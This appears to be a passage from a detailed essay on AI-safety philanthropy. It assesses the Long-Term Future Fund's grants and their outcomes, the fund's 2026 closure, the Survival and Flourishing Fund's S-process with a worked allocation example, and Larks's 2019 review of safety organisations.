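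CEA paid neither the grant for the books nor the one for the former instructor. A private donor paid for the books before CEA had reached a decision. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's website, the instructor's application did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The committee recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA refused again, this time because it considered the work outside the fund's historical scope. Another private donor, who knew of the application, then funded the work. Critics had attacked both grants, but CEA never ruled on whether the evidence for them was good enough.

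The two private donations also bear on the commenter's count of 20 grants, worth $673,150, that other donors would have missed. Besides Jacob L.'s forecasting platform ($27,000), at least four of those 20 had another possible funder:

- CEA's separate grants programme had considered funding the AI Safety Camp ($25,000).
- The EA Meta Fund, a sister fund, shared the cost of a research post in psychology ($50,000).
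- Private donors paid for the books ($28,000) and the former instructor ($20,000).

Leaving out all five gives 15 grants worth $523,150, or 57% of the money recommended. Even this figure is uncertain, because the private donors might never have heard of the two projects without the fund, and some of the remaining 15 might have found money if they had kept looking. In one case there is direct evidence that the fund made a difference, since the EA Meta Fund had turned down a community centre in Moscow before the LTFF gave it $50,000.

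The commenter also gave a more cautious count of 16 grants worth $535,150, which left out four that other readers had criticised. But whether a project is controversial is a separate question from whether anyone else would fund it. A controversial project may have no other willing funders, though that doesn't make it a good project.

### How the grants turned out

The main later evidence is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a June 2021 review of the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Gooen, himself a grantee, had suggested the review. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged the results mostly without contacting anyone. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

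| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. He was disappointed at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. His own table shows a somewhat higher rate, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) meeting or exceeding expectations. Those 11 received 41% of the money. Of the 17 grants he could judge, 65% met or exceeded expectations. Depending on how the other six turned out, the overall rate could be between 48% and 74%. Those six are not necessarily failures. When Sempere followed up on some grants with little trace online, he found that the work existed but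 was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere kept most of his assessments private, to avoid embarrassing people who had taken reasonable risks. The two he published were favourable. The nine videos that Miles made in the two years after his grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before it. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, while noting that views don't measure how many people became researchers or donors. The Moscow centre survived until it could support itself, and was still running events online in 2021. He rated that grant as successful as expected, relying partly on the organiser's own account.

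These results only weakly support the fund's willingness to back unproven people, because one person judged the grants against his own expectations and the published table does not separate the April round from the earlier one. Sempere also did not compare the managers' friends with strangers, so the complaint about personal ties remains untested. He observed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to succeed much more often. This gives some support to critics who wanted a track record, although a fund that required one would favour people who could afford to start without pay.

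### The end of the fund

The fund's managers announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). According to Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The 49 grants of 2019 therefore account for about 5% of that money.

The fund's last leader, Caleb Parikh, who posts as calebp (2026), explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. He wrote that few others made grants for AI safety when the fund began, but several now made them in large numbers. He and his colleagues also had other work that they considered more valuable. Many of the grants he was most excited about, including some to individuals and companies, had created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and over time he had begun to consider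 only grants that CEA could easily handle. He called this a reasonable choice for CEA but not one he wanted to make himself. The failed grant to the former instructor had been an early example of the same difficulty.

The closure also affected other donors. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the charity Giving What We Can explained that its fund had relied on just two grantmakers since 2023, the LTFF and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, and that both were closing.

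About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had recently started. Lightcone waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the fee mattered little, because in such a small field many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Critics had raised much the same objection in 2019.

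The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. Its grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, so its minimum is roughly the same as the old fund's. But it has a full-time head and plans to publish quarterly reports, which is much closer to what the critics of 2019 had asked for. calebp still doubted that full-time grantmaking was the best way to develop good judgement, because it leaves little time for building organisations or doing technical work. Lundin promised the first report before the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge the fund by its reports rather than its launch announcement.

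## Two ways of comparing organisations: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Larks's review

Much of the criticism of the LTFF concerned how heavily its grants depended on a few people's opinions. The SFF, which started in the same year, also relied on a handful of advisers but used a calculation to combine their views. Larks, a donor who published a long review in December 2019, compared organisations mainly by reading their published research.

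### From BERI to the SFF

Until 2019 BERI gave Tallinn's money to organisations working on existential risk. It then announced that it would hand this work to separate teams or processes, and that its co-founder Andrew Critch would oversee the change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started with about $2 million that BERI had received from Tallinn. It was a donor-advised fund, meaning an account at a charity from which advisers recommend grants. Its first advisers were BERI's board members, so the fund was formally separate from BERI but run by the same people.

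The SFF made its first grants in the third quarter of 2019, giving $880,000 to six established organisations. The careers charity 80,000 Hours received $280,000 and LessWrong $260,000. Habryka, who was helping to distribute the next round, then invited applications in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019). The plan was to give away between $1 million and $2 million.

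Only charities could apply, mainly because paying individuals was legally and administratively harder. A project without charitable status had to find a charity to sponsor it, though university researchers could apply through their universities. The rule excluded many of the people the LTFF supported. Three days before the deadline, Habryka wrote that not many applications had come in.

### How the S-process worked

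Six advisers, whom the SFF called Recommenders, assessed the applicants. For each applicant, they entered a marginal value function in a spreadsheet, estimating how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant had already received. These values usually fall as a grant grows, because a charity spends the first $50,000 on its best plan and the next $50,000 on something less useful.

The round's two funders, Tallinn and the SFF itself, wrote similar functions for the advisers. These functions determined how much weight each adviser's estimates carried. The spreadsheet then simulated many ways of delegating the money and produced proposed grants, which the funders could adjust.

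Any adviser could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explained that a veto kept the grant off the round's public list, but that Tallinn or the SFF could still pay it. The veto was therefore weaker than the one LTFF members had over each other's choices.

The SFF did not publish a formula with its announcement, so this invented example uses a simple rule to show roughly how such a calculation works. A funder has $60,000 and trusts two advisers, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns assigning $10,000 to the applicant they think would use it best, and each can see what the other has assigned. The table gives the good each adviser expects from each successive $10,000, in arbitrary units.

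| | Ana: research group | Ana: training camp | Ben: research group | Ben: training camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second $10,000 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Third $10,000 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth $10,000 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ana starts by giving the research group its first $10,000, which she values at 10. Ben values the group's second $10,000 at 4 and the camp's first at 8, so he chooses the camp. Ana gives the group its second $10,000. Ben now values the next $10,000 at 3 for the group and 5 for the camp, so he chooses the camp again. On their last turns, Ana chooses the group, and Ben chooses the camp because he values the next $10,000 at 1 for the group and 4 for the camp. Each applicant ends up with $30,000.

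If Ben had given his half without knowing Ana's plans, he would have put $10,000 into the group. The group would then have received $40,000 and the camp $20,000. He would have spent that $10,000 on something he valued at only 1, because Ana was already paying for the group's better plans. They would have reached the same split if they had averaged their estimates before dividing the money.

The camp gets half the money even though Ana thinks it nearly worthless. This is deliberate, since the SFF wanted to favour applicants that excited at least one adviser over those that everybody mildly liked. The LTFF had tried to do the same by giving each member a share of the budget. The two methods also have a similar weakness. If Ben overrates the camp because he likes its organisers, the calculation will pass his mistake on to the funder. The funder can protect itself mainly by giving Ben less money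 to assign. If Ana assigned $40,000 and Ben $20,000, the camp would get $20,000.

### What the first open round funded

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the round distributed $2.01 million, just above the top of the planned range. Tallinn provided slightly more than half. Twenty organisations received money, and the largest total, $300,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute.

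Four recipients worked directly on AI:

- Ought received $250,000 for its work on factored cognition.
- Median Group, which studied how soon advanced AI might arrive, received $170,000.
- AI Impacts, which did similar forecasting research, received $100,000.
- A conference on AI, ethics and society received $30,000.

Together they received $550,000, or 27% of the round. The share rises to 48% if we include 80,000 Hours, CFAR, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which all did some AI-related work. Ought's grant was five times what the LTFF had given it in April.

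The SFF published the amounts of its grants but not the reasons for them. One reader asked why $100,000 had gone to OAK (Optimizing Awakening and Kindness), a group that ran meditation retreats. Habryka replied that he had not recommended that grant and that the adviser who had would need to explain it. By contrast, the donors who complained about the LTFF's reasoning in April had been able to read it.

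### The same advisers at two funds

Five of the six advisers agreed to be named: Critch, Habryka, Zhu, Alex Flint and Eric Rogstad. Habryka and Zhu were also on the LTFF's committee, which by then had four members, so a donor could not treat the two funds' support for CFAR and Ought as two independent opinions. The public list does not show whose estimates led to a grant, so outsiders could not tell how much the two men had influenced it.

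CFAR, which received $200,000 in this round, is the harder case because Critch had helped to found it and Habryka was technically its employee. The SFF's announcement included no rule for advisers with such ties, whereas the LTFF had at least an informal one.

Vetting took a lot of time, and the overlap helped because an adviser who had already studied an applicant for one fund could use that knowledge at the other. The two funds were still distinct, since the SFF had four other advisers and Tallinn chose the weights on his own money. But having both added less independent judgement than their separate names suggested.

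Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who advised the SFF in 2021 and 2024, had a wider worry of this kind. *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* describes effective altruism as an increasingly political and "insider-biased system". *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* explains that advisers judge applicants according to Tallinn's charitable goals. The process therefore brings in more opinions about how to reach those goals than about what they should be.

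The SFF now changes its advisers regularly, so no two people keep the same influence for long. It still draws them partly from the organisations that need funding. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine advisers, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

### The SFF in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026 had a general track with six advisers, and freedom and fairness tracks with three each. Separate rounds covered climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million planned for each. Both charities and companies could apply, but independent researchers still had to find a sponsor.

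The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but the total was $63.64 million, about 32 times the amount distributed in the open round of 2019. Much of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. The amounts the fund lists beside his name add up to about $29 million, a little under half of the total. More people now have a say in how Moskovitz's money is spent, but the field still depends heavily on him.

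AI received 86% of the SFF's money in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), whose author thought earlier rounds had been more varied. Habryka's Lightcone Commons has also adopted the S-process. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the Commons' first funders include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, and it aims to run four rounds a year.

### How Larks compared organisations

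In 2019, someone with a few thousand dollars to give, too little to commission six advisers, could read Larks's review, the fourth in a yearly series. Larks had worked in institutional investment and assessed charities roughly as a securities analyst assesses companies. Larks aimed to read what each organisation had produced over the year, compare it with what the organisation had spent, and see how long its money would last.

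Larks relied mainly on public information, which readers could check and which did not favour the reviewer's friends. The review covered papers from December 2018 to November 2019, and Larks commented briefly on each. Larks also sent draft sections to most of the organisations. Larks did not generally check proofs and trusted researchers to report their experiments honestly.

Comparing output with budget shows what the average dollar achieved, but a donor needs to know what another dollar would achieve. Larks therefore also estimated each group's "runway", its cash and pledged funding divided by its planned budget for 2020. A group with more than about 18 months' runway had a weaker claim to more funding.

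| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Runway in years | Larks's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $2,000,000 | $2,150,000 | 2.2 | Give |
| MIRI | $6,000,000 | $6,800,000 | 1.4 | Do not give |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 | Give |
| AI Impacts | $316,398 | $325,000 | 0.8 | Wait for larger projects |
| Ought | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | 0.7 | Give |

Larks weighed everything subjectively, so the figures alone did not determine who got a donation. CHAI had the longest runway of the five and still got one, while AI Impacts had less than a year's money and did not. Larks wrote the conclusions in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own first.

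CHAI won support because its research impressed Larks, it worked well with mainstream machine learning researchers, and there were few other ways to fund technical safety work. One of the papers Larks called excellent was by Alex Turner, whom the LTFF had funded in April. It tested his approach to limiting a system's impact, using randomly chosen goals, and Larks admitted not really understanding why it worked. Larks acknowledged this serious limit on such a review, saying that technical papers seemed the most valuable but essays were much easier for a non-expert to judge.

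GCRI's output fell in 2019 even though it had taken on a second full-time employee. Its staff blamed the timing of publications and a decision to put quality first. Larks still planned to donate, in case the drop was bad luck, but wanted to see more output the following year. A single year's publications are weak evidence about a group this small.

### Larks on the three funders

Larks had doubted the LTFF while Beckstead ran it, for much the same reasons as Gaensbauer. By the end of 2019 the fund had changed enough that Larks planned to donate to it for the first time. It now supported small projects that individual donors could not find or pay for on their own, and Larks admired Habryka's openness about his reasoning.

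Larks still objected that more than a quarter of the recommended money was for large organisations, which donors could easily assess and support directly. CFAR alone accounted for about a fifth. Larks described this as a mild "tax" on people who gave to the fund for its small projects. The resubmitted grant to the former CFAR instructor also made Larks worry that the fund might sometimes provide comfortable positions for members of the community. Habryka replied that the committee had not endorsed that grant a second time, and that sorting out its legal problems had taken until the next round.

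Larks gave donors no such verdict on Open Philanthropy or the SFF. Larks declared a conflict of interest with both, and listed some of their grants without judging their effectiveness. This was honest, but it left donors without an assessment of the largest funder in the field. Larks also didn't abstain entirely, and elsewhere in the review criticised Open Philanthropy for sometimes covering only 50% or 60% of what a charity needed. Larks thought this forced charities to spend money on finding other donors, and could leave good projects without funding. The question is harder than Larks allowed, because a charity that gets all its money from the field's dominant funder is in a worse position if that funder changes its mind.

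### What published work leaves out

MIRI was the hardest organisation to assess by this method because it had decided in late 2018 to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Larks had given to MIRI for many years and considered its work hard to replace, but declined to give in 2019 because of this secrecy and MIRI's already large budget.

Larks took the case for secrecy seriously. Some safety research might help people build dangerous systems, and donors who insist on seeing results could push researchers to publish things they should not. But an outsider can't distinguish a group with important secrets from one that has found nothing or wrongly believes its work matters. Secrecy could also make the field look unproductive to potential recruits. MIRI did publish some research, including the paper on mesa-optimisation that Skalse had co-written, which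 Larks thought excellent.

In the previous year's review, Larks had suggested getting around this problem by having large donors read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but its limited vetting of MIRI would have made its endorsement less reassuring.

The method also missed research still in progress, including most of what AI Impacts did that year, and activities that do not produce papers. Larks left out most outreach because it was hard to know who deserved credit for growing interest in AI safety, and doubted that political work would help before AI researchers agreed on the problem. CSET had received most of the year's money and did not need small donors, so Larks described it briefly and did not assess its research. Rohin Shah, a researcher at CHAI, reviewed the same period by topic in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which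 also covered only public work.

A new organisation does badly in this kind of comparison because it has little to show. Larks thought this was right for donors without inside knowledge. In his view, people close to a new group should fund it first, and larger numbers of less informed donors should join once it has results, much as a start-up later sells shares to the public. This is close to Habryka's idea of a pipeline, and it explains how Larks could insist on track records and still give to the LTFF.

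They disagreed more about how insiders should choose. Larks thought many funders around San Francisco looked for someone brilliant who "gets it", and so gave too much to good talkers and to people they knew. Larks believed even those with close personal knowledge should pay more attention to past results. Turner's earlier research partly answers this objection in his case, but Habryka's grant to Manheim is a better example of what worried Larks.

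Some readers objected to how the review treated reserves. Seth Baum, who ran GCRI, said that a charity with little money in hand may struggle to hire experienced people with families and mortgages. Another commenter argued that such a charity is more likely to chase quick, impressive results to win its next donation. This second objection is a problem for a review that judges organisations on a year's papers, because a group that knows donors will count its publications has a reason to choose work it can finish within the year.
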